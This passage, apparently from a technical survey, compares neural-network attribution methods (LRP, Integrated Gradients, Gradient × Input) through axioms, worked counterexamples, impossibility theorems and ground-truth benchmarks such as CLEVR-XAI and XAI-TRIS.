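The very poor CLEVR result for the ε-rule in every layer is therefore also a result for ordinary Gradient × Input, rather than separate evidence against LRP. Arras, Osman and Samek reported a better figure for Gradient × Input, but they used a variant that squares the gradient before multiplying by the pixel's value, and the proof doesn't apply to it. The ε-rule also works layer by layer, so LRP's advantage on CLEVR comes from the choice of rule.

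Even with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients differs from Gradient × Input on this network, partly because the ordinary biases and the constants that batch normalisation adds can switch ReLUs on or off along the path. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the batch-normalisation constants are often much larger than the ordinary biases in practical networks. Training a Relation Network without biases would therefore not be enough to make the two methods agree if it kept batch normalisation in its usual form.

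The question also acts as a bias for the pixels. It stays fixed while the image changes, so it adds a constant to each neuron in the first layer of the pair MLP, and that constant varies between questions. Even with every ordinary bias and added constant removed, halving the pixel values would not halve the score, and the two methods could still disagree. A grey baseline adds another difference, because the equivalence holds only for a baseline of zero.

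The LSTM processes only the question, so its gates don't cause the differences between pixel heatmaps. They do cause differences between the word relevances, because the methods divide a product's relevance between its factors differently. An LSTM also lacks the scaling property, even without biases, because the sigmoid function in its gates outputs 0.5 for an input of zero.

For text, the choice of product rule can determine whether the heatmap is useful. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested several rules on an LSTM that rated the sentiment of film reviews. In 1,849 sentences, they deleted up to five words in order of relevance and measured the change in accuracy. LRP-all was among the best methods at finding words that supported the correct class. The equal split did little better than deleting words at random, although it matches Integrated Gradients on a single product. The equal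 split sends half the relevance to a gate at every multiplication, and that half then flows to the words that set the gate.

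## What each method guarantees, and whether the guarantees matter

When attribution methods disagree, experiments do not always show which is wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could not think of a test that separated the effects of an unnatural test image, a faulty network and a faulty attribution method. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, they therefore listed properties, or axioms, that a good method should have, and proved which methods have them. A proof covers every network that meets its conditions, not just the networks used in an experiment.

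### Five properties

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets non-zero relevance. The other four properties already appeared in the argument for a straight path:

- The dummy property: zero relevance for a feature that the score never depends on.
- Linearity: the same weighted sum for relevances as for networks.
- Symmetry: equal relevance for interchangeable features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.
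- Implementation invariance: the same relevances for networks that compute the same function.

The sensitivity axiom differs from sensitivity in the earlier sense, the rate at which the score changes. A plain gradient measures that rate exactly but breaks the axiom when the score has saturated. Linearity matters most when an answer is chosen using a weighted sum of several networks' scores. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* explains, a feature's relevance for the combined score should then be the sum of its relevances for the separate networks, with the same weights.

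In the table below, "no" means that the method fails to satisfy the property for at least one network. Gradient × Input and LRP have no baseline setting, so their entries for sensitivity and symmetry assume a baseline of zero. The entries for the ε-rule apply to networks of weighted sums and ReLUs, with $\epsilon$ close to 0.

| Property | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | LRP, ε-rule | LRP, α1β0-rule |
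|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dummy property | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes, with a shared baseline | Yes | No |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes, with a shared baseline | Yes | No |

The ε-rule has the same entries as Gradient × Input because the two give the same relevances in these networks. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* says that LRP deals with sensitivity by using a baseline, but LRP as described here has no baseline. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, both LRP rules assign the whole score to the outer bias and zero relevance to $x$.

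A small network shows why the α1β0-rule fails the other four properties. Suppose the score is $x_1 + x_2 - x_2$, with a separate hidden neuron for each term, and the input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 9$. The score is 1. The α1β0-rule ignores the contribution of −9 and divides the score in proportion to the contributions of 1 and 9, so $x_1$ gets 0.1 and $x_2$ gets 0.9. This breaks the dummy property, because $x_2$ has no effect on the score. It also breaks implementation invariance, because the rule would give $x_1$ all the relevance in a network that computes $x_1$ directly. Linearity requires relevances of (1, 0), the difference between those for $x_1 + x_2$, which are (1, 9), and those for $x_2$, which are (0, 9). Adding $x_2 - x_2$ to $x_1 + x_2$ in the same way breaks symmetry.

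*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) added a layer with two cancelling neurons to an image classifier in which some regions of the image had no connection to the score. The classifier's output stayed the same, but the α1β0-rule then assigned most of the relevance to the disconnected regions. Training is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation, but the rule can still overrate a feature less severely wherever positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

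The methods rank differently on CLEVR than in the table, where Integrated Gradients is best and the α1β0-rule is worst. On CLEVR, the α1β0-rule put more relevance on the right object than Integrated Gradients did with any of the baselines, and the ε-rule, which has four of the five properties, did very poorly.

### The argument from equal functions

Implementation invariance is the property that critics most often hold against LRP. Their argument runs as follows:

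1. An explanation of an answer concerns the function that turns inputs into scores.
2. Two networks that compute the same function therefore deserve the same explanation.
3. LRP can give two such networks different relevances.
4. LRP is therefore unsound.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) made an early version of this argument, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives two reasons for it. First, attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and this definition does not refer to how the network is built. Second, training can end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting values, and it would be undesirable for the heatmap to differ between them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without the axiom, relevances may carry information about a network's architecture.

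Gradients satisfy the axiom because, by the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to an input is the same whether one computes it directly or through intermediate steps. LRP divides finite amounts instead of multiplying slopes, and the chain rule does not generally hold for finite amounts. It does hold for the ε-rule in ReLU networks, where each ratio equals a slope.

Ramnath and colleagues cited this argument when they chose Integrated Gradients over LRP for their study of question-answering networks on SQuAD. They also objected that LRP-like methods need a different implementation for each architecture, which would have made their four networks hard to compare. Developers still prove that their new methods have the property. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), whose method follows assumed causal relations between features, proves this on the condition that those relations stay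 fixed while the network varies. It argues that this condition adds no restriction, because the axiom compares two models under the same set-up.

### Whether LRP breaks the axiom

The best-known counterexample depends on how LRP treats biases. It uses two networks,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

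The networks $f$ and $g$ compute the same function, because their inner sums differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, both output 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports LRP relevances of (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

Those LRP figures come from a denominator that omits the bias, so the bias's relevance goes to the inputs. With the bias included, as in the rules defined earlier, the ε-rule gives (3, −1) for both networks and the α1β0-rule gives (1, 0) for both. The counterexample therefore refutes only the version of LRP that omits the bias from the denominator. The cancelling neurons are better evidence against the α1β0-rule.

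LRP also passes in some cases that arise easily in training. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the function unchanged, and so does doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Neither change affects any neuron's share of the contributions to the layer above, so the relevances stay the same under both rules, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$.

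### A product of three factors

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler counterexample that uses multiplication. The function $x_1x_2x_3$ outputs 24 at (2, 3, 4). A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. In this example, LRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors.

If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the last multiplication gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which is then split into 6 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 instead. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does not depend on the grouping. The product has degree 3, so by the earlier formula each feature gets a third of its Gradient × Input relevance, which is 24/3 = 8.

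| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP on $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient × Input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The equal split breaks other properties too. At (2, 2, 2), the first grouping gives relevances of 2, 2 and 4, even though the three factors are interchangeable. A network that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3 - x_1(x_2x_3) + x_4$ always outputs $x_4$, but at the original values $x_1$ gets a relevance of −6 and $x_3$ gets 6.

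The LRP-all rule for products avoids this problem. If $x_3$ is the signal and the other two factors are gates, LRP-all gives $x_3$ the full 24 under both groupings. This attribution is invariant, but it depends on someone deciding which factor is the signal.

### The same attention network computed in two ways

You and colleagues also tested the equal split on a trained network. Attention, the central operation in transformers, multiplies three matrices computed from the input, called the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications. Linear attention can leave it out, which makes the grouping a matter of choice:

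$$(QK^\top)V = Q(K^\top V).$$

The experiment used two linear-attention networks with the same weights, one for each grouping, to classify MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. Both were 85% accurate. It tested AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that splits a product's relevance equally between its factors. For each image, the experiment measured the correlation between the two networks' relevances, and between each network's relevances and its leave-one-out scores, which come from setting one pixel at a time to zero.

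| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out, first network | With leave-one-out, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The 0.79 result shows that the grouping affects heatmaps on real images as well as in a three-number example. But Integrated Gradients, which passed the invariance test perfectly, tended to give higher relevance to pixels with lower leave-one-out scores. You et al. conclude that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful. The experiment supports the claim that invariance is not sufficient, but does not show that it is necessary.

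The −0.37 is also hard to interpret. Leave-one-out scores measure contribution poorly when features act together, and in this network every pixel's effect passes through products of three factors. You and colleagues also rescaled each heatmap to add up to 1. This reverses every sign in a heatmap whose total is negative, which may have affected the result.

### Explaining the structure

A defender of LRP can reject the premise that an explanation should depend only on the function a network computes. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) say in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* that LRP explains predictions from a "message-passing point of view", which the network's structure affects by design. On this view, two networks that reach the same answer in different ways should get different explanations.

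The neuroscientist David Marr similarly distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and how it implements that algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies his three levels to neural networks. The levels matter because two programs can both sort every list correctly, one by swapping neighbouring items and the other by merging shorter sorted lists, and still need different explanations of how they work.

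This is a fair reason to study a network's structure, but a weaker defence of heatmaps that change with it. A heatmap assigns numbers to inputs and cannot show an algorithm. LRP gives $x_3$ twice the relevance of $x_1$ only because $x_3$ enters at the last multiplication, but a reader will think that $x_3$ contributed more. A description of the structure is not always a good explanation either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that one can always write down every step of a network's computation, and that this list proves the network gives its output but is usually too long to be illuminating.

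An implementation-invariant method can still expose shortcuts. In the CLEVR scene with two brown cubes, a network can answer "brown" without finding the cylinder. This shortcut would fail in a scene where the cubes have different colours, so a network that uses it computes a different function from one that finds the cylinder. An invariant method can therefore give the two networks different heatmaps.

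The argument against LRP shows that the method's exact scores can depend on arbitrary choices about how to write the network down, but only experiments can show whether LRP marks the wrong object in a particular network's heatmap.

### Canonisation

One way to make these choices less arbitrary is to rewrite the network in a standard form before applying LRP, which is called canonisation. Its main use is to merge batch normalisation with a neighbouring layer. If batch normalisation turns $x$ into $sx + t$, and the next layer has weight $w$ and bias $b$, the two layers compute

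$$w(sx + t) + b = (ws)x + (wt + b),$$

so a single layer with weight $ws$ and bias $wt + b$ can replace them. The function is unchanged, but the α1β0-rule may divide relevance differently because it now sees different contributions and biases.

In the Relation Network's CNN, batch normalisation comes after each ReLU, so Pahde and colleagues merged it with the following convolution. They merged the last batch normalisation layer with the first layer of the pair MLP, changing the weights for the image cells but not those for the question. They note that at the edges of the image, where convolutions fill in missing values, the merged bias would have to vary with position, but an ordinary convolution has the same bias everywhere.

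They then measured relevance rank accuracy on CLEVR-XAI. Simple questions concern one object, and complex questions involve relations between several.

| Rules | Questions | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| α1β0 in hidden layers, box-rule for pixels | Simple | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| α1β0 in hidden layers, box-rule for pixels | Complex | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| α1β0 in every layer | Simple | 0.64 | 0.61 |
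| α1β0 in every layer | Complex | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The unchanged result for simple questions agrees with the earlier finding by Osman and colleagues that merging did not make heatmaps more accurate. Results for image classifiers were also mixed. With the α1β0-rule in every layer, merging raised rank accuracy from 0.58 to 0.72 on DenseNet-121 but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.67 on EfficientNet-B0. A standard form makes heatmaps easier to compare, but LRP doesn't necessarily work best in that form.

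Merging batch normalisation also would not remove other violations, such as those caused by a pair of cancelling neurons, or determine how a product's factors are grouped. For transformers, You et al. suggest canonising larger attention blocks, but they did not test this. In their three-factor example, treating the whole product as one step and splitting its relevance three ways would give each factor 8, as Integrated Gradients does.

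### Choices the axioms leave open

The five properties do not fully determine how a method assigns scores. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both have all five, but they can give different scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight path. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because neither can raise the output without the other. The paper calls the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

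The baseline is another such choice. Integrated Gradients has the five properties with either a black or a grey baseline, so the properties can't explain why grey did so much better on CLEVR. Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually comes down to which axioms one prefers. In these cases, agreeing on the axioms would still not settle which explanation is correct.

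### Predicting the effect of a small change

A stronger objection is that some desirable properties make relevances uninformative about certain questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value.

Suppose a user sees a feature's relevance and wants to know whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the score. With only one feature, a complete method has to return the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. Take two functions with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

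$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & x > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Both functions rise from 0 to 1, so $x$ gets a relevance of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ raises $f_A$ and lowers $f_B$. The user can't tell from the relevance which function the network computes, but can tell from the gradient, which is 1 for $f_A$ and −1 for $f_B$.

Linearity extends the problem to many features. In this theorem, it means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the relevance it would get from its own function alone. The general result concerns any two ways in which the score might respond to a feature near its present value. Let $p$ and $q$ be the user's worst-case chances of correctly recognising each of them from the relevances. Then

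$$p + q \le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the relevances and tosses a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, so the relevances guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary within a range around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the user cannot rule out networks that behave in either way within the range and follow a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can compute such functions.

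The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that Integrated Gradients fails on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing. On tabular data, plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests used single pixels, whose effects are usually small, so they are weak evidence about whether a heatmap can locate a whole object.

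Even under the theorem, Integrated Gradients correctly describes linear models, and the gradient can detect whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change. A user can also run the network repeatedly with different values of the feature, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend when the question is precise enough. The theorem covers only attribution methods that depend solely on the function, the input and the baseline, so it does not cover LRP. However, LRP does not necessarily answer such questions any better.

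The theorem limits the conclusions a user can draw from the relevances, but it does not show that Integrated Gradients is wrong about contribution. In both examples, $x$ is responsible for a rise of 1 from the baseline. The error is to read that number as a prediction about small changes. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Integrated Gradients does satisfy completeness and linearity.

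### Two demands on one heatmap

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no method with one number per feature can, in general, meet two particular requirements at once for piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. The first is a broad form of completeness, which means that the score, or its difference from a baseline's score, can be calculated from the heatmaps and inputs. The second is weak dependence, which means that all inputs in the same linear region get the same heatmap.

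Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. Integrated Gradients starts from (0, 0).

| Input | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, the score is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Which feature gets more relevance still changes between inputs, because the path also crosses the region where $x_2$ has the larger weight. A measure of contribution from (0, 0) should show this change, since $x_2$ produced most of the early rise in the score, though Srinivas and Fleuret find it counterintuitive.

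The conflict therefore matters only to someone who wants both properties from one heatmap. Weight × value violates weak dependence even in a linear model. The theorem also does not rule out explanations that contain more numbers than a heatmap. A linear function of $D$ features has $D$ weights and a bias, one number more than a heatmap can hold. Srinivas and Fleuret's full gradients, which include relevances for the biases, have both properties.

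## Ground-truth masks and the measures built on them

The axioms can't show whether a particular heatmap marks the right part of a picture. Testing that requires pictures in which the relevant pixels are known. Many earlier tests used photographs with a box drawn around the main object. Osman and colleagues object that a classifier may also rely on the background, and that the usual overlap score favours heatmaps that fill the whole box, even if the classifier used only part of it. CLEVR-XAI replaces the boxes with masks that mark the exact pixels of the objects a correct answer should depend on.

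### From program to mask

To find each object's pixels, Osman and colleagues rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for each object. The question's program then determines which objects belong in the mask.

The simple questions come only from templates that ask about the shape, colour, size or material of one object. Each of 10,000 images started with four questions, and discarding the ill-posed ones left 39,761. Each question has a Single Object mask, which contains only the object the question asks about, and an All Objects mask, which contains everything except the background. The masks are slightly wider than the objects because shrinking the images to 128 × 128 pixels blurs the edges, and the masks include every pixel an object touches.

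The other 100,000 questions are complex, with programs of up to 24 steps. Which objects matter is less obvious for these questions, so the dataset has four kinds of mask for them. The dataset's page, *CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022), gives the example "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" Suppose the scene has three large objects (a metal sphere, a metal cylinder and a rubber cube) and three small ones (a metal cube, a rubber sphere and a rubber cylinder). A program for this question could run as follows.

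| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the metal objects | Large metal sphere, large metal cylinder, small metal cube |
| Keep the spheres | Large metal sphere |
| Check that exactly one is left | Large metal sphere |
| Find the other objects of that size | Large metal cylinder, large rubber cube |
| Check whether there are any | Yes |

The four masks would then contain these objects:

- Unique: the objects that the program singles out, here only the large metal sphere.
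- Unique First-non-empty: the same sphere, plus the first non-empty set of objects found by reading the program backwards, here the large cylinder and the large cube.
- Union: every object that any of the steps returned, which adds the small metal cube.
- All Objects: all six.

The Unique mask leaves out the objects that make the answer "yes". A network must find at least one other large object to answer properly, but any relevance assigned to those objects counts as an error. The Union mask includes the small metal cube only because the program filters by material first. If it filtered by shape first, the mask would contain the small rubber sphere instead, although the answer would be the same. The mask therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of filter order, much as LRP's relevances can depend on how a network groups its multiplications.

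Some questions lack one or more masks. For example, 10,127 have no Unique mask because their programs never single out an object. When comparing methods, Osman and colleagues also left out counting questions, which the network answered less well, and existence questions whose correct answer was "no", because no object in the scene matches the description.

### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Let $G$ be the set of $K$ pixels in the mask, $T_K$ the $K$ pixels with the highest relevance, and $R_p$ the relevance of pixel $p$ as one non-negative number for all three colour channels. In symbols, the two accuracy measures from the earlier CLEVR comparisons are

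$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}, \qquad \text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}.$$

Suppose an image has ten pixels. The two in the mask have relevances of 4 and 3, and the other eight have 0.5 each. The mask holds 7 of the 11 units of relevance, so mass accuracy is 0.64. The two pixels with the highest relevance are both in the mask, so rank accuracy is 1. The table also shows both measures if every relevance is squared, and if the relevance of one pixel outside the mask rises to 10.

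| Heatmap | Mass accuracy | Mass accuracy after squaring | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| One outside pixel raised to 10 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Squaring helps when the highest relevances are in the mask and hurts when they are not. It has no effect on rank accuracy, which depends only on the order of the pixels by relevance. Rank accuracy would still be 0.5 if the outside pixel's relevance were 1,000 instead of 10.

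The measures also differ when relevance is concentrated on only part of an object. If the two mask pixels have relevances of 7 and 0.4, mass accuracy is 0.65, almost the same as before. But the weaker mask pixel now ranks below the outside pixels, so rank accuracy falls to 0.5. Mass accuracy is the fairer measure if the network needs only part of an object, such as the bright reflection that distinguishes metal from rubber.

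What counts as a good score depends on the size of the mask, so scores for different masks are not comparable. A Single Object mask covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels on average, so a heatmap that spreads its relevance evenly over the image has a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Spreading it evenly over the objects alone gives about 0.16. With the All Objects mask, the same two heatmaps would score about 0.16 and 1. On the complex questions, Integrated Gradients has a mass accuracy of 0.67 with the Unique mask and 0.97 with the All Objects mask for the same heatmaps.

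### Pooling the colour channels

Pooling turns a pixel's three channel relevances into one non-negative number. There is no agreed way to pool, so Osman and colleagues tried six methods in the 2020 version of their study. The table shows the number each method gives for a pixel with channel relevances of −3, 2 and −1, followed by the average accuracies on 39,027 correctly answered simple questions with the Single Object mask.

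| Pooling | Result for (−3, 2, −1) | LRP, mass | Integrated Gradients, mass | LRP, rank | Integrated Gradients, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 3.7 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 2 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
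| Sum, or zero if negative | 0 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Changing only the pooling raises mass accuracy from 0.53 to 0.80 for LRP, from 0.38 to 0.68 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.15 to 0.29 for Gradient × Input. The methods rank in the same order in every row, but squaring the relevances of Integrated Gradients and not those of LRP would put Integrated Gradients ahead of LRP, with 0.68 against at most 0.56.

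For each method and measure, Osman and colleagues reported the pooling that scored best, which for mass accuracy always involved squaring. Without squaring, 53% of LRP's relevance was on the right object, not the 80% that its reported mass accuracy of 0.80 suggests. Squaring almost removes faint relevance spread across the picture, and it also breaks completeness.

Most kinds of pooling do not distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it. This matters little for LRP here, because the α1β0-rule produces no negative relevances when the target score is positive, and the last three rows are the same. Integrated Gradients does produce negative relevances, and its rank accuracy falls from 0.47 to 0.34 when pixels with a negative total are set to zero. Evidently, many of the pixels it marks on the right object count against the network's answer.

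### From the right object to a faithful heatmap

The masks directly measure plausibility, which is how well a heatmap matches what a person would expect. They measure faithfulness only if the network relied on the same pixels. For example, software that ignored the network, ran the question's program and coloured in the target object would produce heatmaps that score 1 on both measures but reveal nothing about the network.

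The scores probably still reflect something about the network, because Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP have no access to the question's program. A method could find objects in general by picking out edges or colours, but a scene has 6.5 objects on average, and the method can pick out the right one only through the network's processing of the question. A high score with the Single Object mask is therefore much stronger evidence than a high score with the All Objects mask. It shows that the network's computation singles out that object, but not that each pixel received the right share of relevance, or that the heatmap explains why the network answered "metal" rather than "rubber".

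A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may have used something outside the mask. One possibility is that it looked at the wrong object and was right by luck. That would happen about half the time on questions about size or material, which have two possible answers, but only about one time in eight on questions about colour. If lucky answers lowered the averages much, the scores should be noticeably higher on colour questions alone. Osman and colleagues computed them separately:

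| Method | Mass accuracy, all simple questions | Mass accuracy, colour questions |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The rank accuracies also differ by no more than 0.02. Lucky answers therefore seem to have little effect, as one would expect from a network that answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

A network could also use an object's shadow to work out its shape. The masks leave shadows out, so a faithful heatmap would then score lower. Osman and colleagues accepted this because they preferred realistic lighting to flat drawings. A shadow gives little information about an object's colour, so the colour results suggest that shadows don't matter much either, though they could still matter for individual questions. Without squaring, about 22% of LRP's relevance and 24% of Integrated Gradients' relevance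 fell outside all the objects, and some of it may have been on shadows the network used.

Questions about size may need even more of the scene. Small target objects cover between 40 and 548 pixels and large ones between 125 and 2,040, depending on how far away they are and whether something hides them. An object of 300 pixels could be small or large, so the network may have to use its position or compare it with neighbouring objects, which the Single Object mask counts as irrelevant.

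When the network answers wrongly, a faithful heatmap can get the lowest possible score. Osman and colleagues give an example in which the question is "What is the color of the rubber ball?" and the network confidently answers "brown", although the ball is yellow. All eleven attribution methods scored 0.0, and the heatmaps suggest that the network relied on a small brown cylinder. In another scene, the network called a small red ball brown, yet LRP scored 0.88, because the network seems to have found the right object but got its colour wrong. Both heatmaps help to explain the network's mistake, but only the second matches the mask. The comparison of methods therefore uses only correct answers.

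A network can also reach a correct answer through a shortcut. In the earlier scene with two brown cubes, the question was "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The Unique mask contains the cylinder and the cube behind it. Suppose a network detects only the cubes and outputs "brown" because both are brown. A faithful heatmap might divide the relevance equally between the cubes, for a mass accuracy of 0.5, while an unfaithful heatmap that marked only the cylinder and the cube behind it would score 1.

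Osman and colleagues argue that the network's uncertainty doesn't invalidate the comparison, because it is the same for every method. This argument works when the network is uncertain and its relevance spreads over several objects. It fails when the network uses a shortcut, because that lowers the score of a faithful method and can raise the score of an unfaithful one. The problem is probably small for the simple questions, since a network that doesn't use the word "tiny" and selects any cyan sphere will usually still select the right one. Complex questions leave more room for shortcuts, so scores against their masks are weaker evidence of faithfulness.

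### Suppressor variables

A network can also have a good reason to use a feature that contains no information about the answer. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two features,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $s$ is the signal to be predicted and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. On its own, $x_2$ says nothing about $s$, but the model needs it to remove the disturbance from $x_1$. They compare it to a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one region of the brain and uses a second, unaffected region to cancel noise.

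The table gives the relevances for a signal of 3 and two different disturbances. The model outputs 3 in both cases.

| Method | $d = 5$, inputs (8, 5) | $d = -5$, inputs (−2, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | (8, −5) | (−2, 5) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (8, −5) | (−2, 5) |
| LRP, ε-rule | (8, −5) | (−2, 5) |
| LRP, α1β0-rule | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |

If only features related to $s$ should get relevance, the α1β0-rule is perfect when the disturbance is positive and completely wrong when it is negative. The other methods always give relevance to the suppressor $x_2$, which is faithful because the model uses it. With a disturbance of 5, setting $x_2$ to zero would change the output from 3 to 8.

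Suppressors may also affect CLEVR-XAI. Osman and colleagues treat the background as uninformative because it is the same grey in every image. But the lighting varies, and a network could use the floor's brightness to correct its estimate of an object's colour. A faithful heatmap would then put some relevance on the floor, which would lower its score against the mask.

### Ground truth from the data

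Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark to test how suppressors affect heatmaps. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, on a noisy background. A network has to sort the images into two classes. There are four versions of the task:

- Linear: the image has either a T-shape near the top left or an L-shape near the bottom right.
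- Multiplicative: the same shapes and positions, but the shape changes the background by multiplication instead of addition.
- Rigid: the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- XOR: both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

The ground truth comes from how the images were made, without reference to any network. A pixel is important if it belongs to a shape that determines the class. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask includes the positions of both the T and the L, because the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L.

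Each task has three kinds of background: independent noise at every pixel, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels are similar, and photographs. The smoothed noise makes pixels just outside a shape resemble the noise underneath it, so a network can use these pixels, called suppressors, to subtract that noise.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a multilayer perceptron and a CNN, and tested sixteen attribution methods on images that the networks classified correctly. One of their measures is mass accuracy, computed on absolute relevances. They chose it partly because a network may need only some of a shape's pixels, and a heatmap should not score lower for highlighting only those.

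They found no best method, because the results varied greatly between tasks and networks. Smoothed noise lowered the scores in most cases, and the drop in mass accuracy was clearest in the rigid task. On the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that does not use the network. The filter did well because the shapes had sharper edges than the smoothed background. It could not do as well on CLEVR's simple questions, because it would mark the edges of every object.

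The study included Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and LRP with the default settings of Captum, a software library. It did not include Gradient × Input, but that method would probably have done about as well as LRP, because Captum's default for LRP is the ε-rule, which gives nearly the same relevances as Gradient × Input in ReLU networks. The results provide little evidence about the α1β0-rule, which was the most accurate form of LRP on CLEVR.

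Clark and colleagues argue that people often expect an explanation to identify features that are truly related to the answer. They think faithfulness tests may be circular, and point out that these tests can also count suppressors as important. Their definition makes sense for a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan show signs of a disease. It is less suitable for someone checking how a network works, because that person would want to know if the network depends on an unaffected region. A low score on XAI-TRIS can therefore mean that a method correctly showed that the network uses a suppressor.

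Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal, a method designed to remove suppressors from the heatmap. It first approximates the network near the input with a linear model. It then replaces each of that model's weights with a number proportional to the covariance between the corresponding feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together in similar training examples. In the example above, the output is $s$, which doesn't vary with $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets zero.

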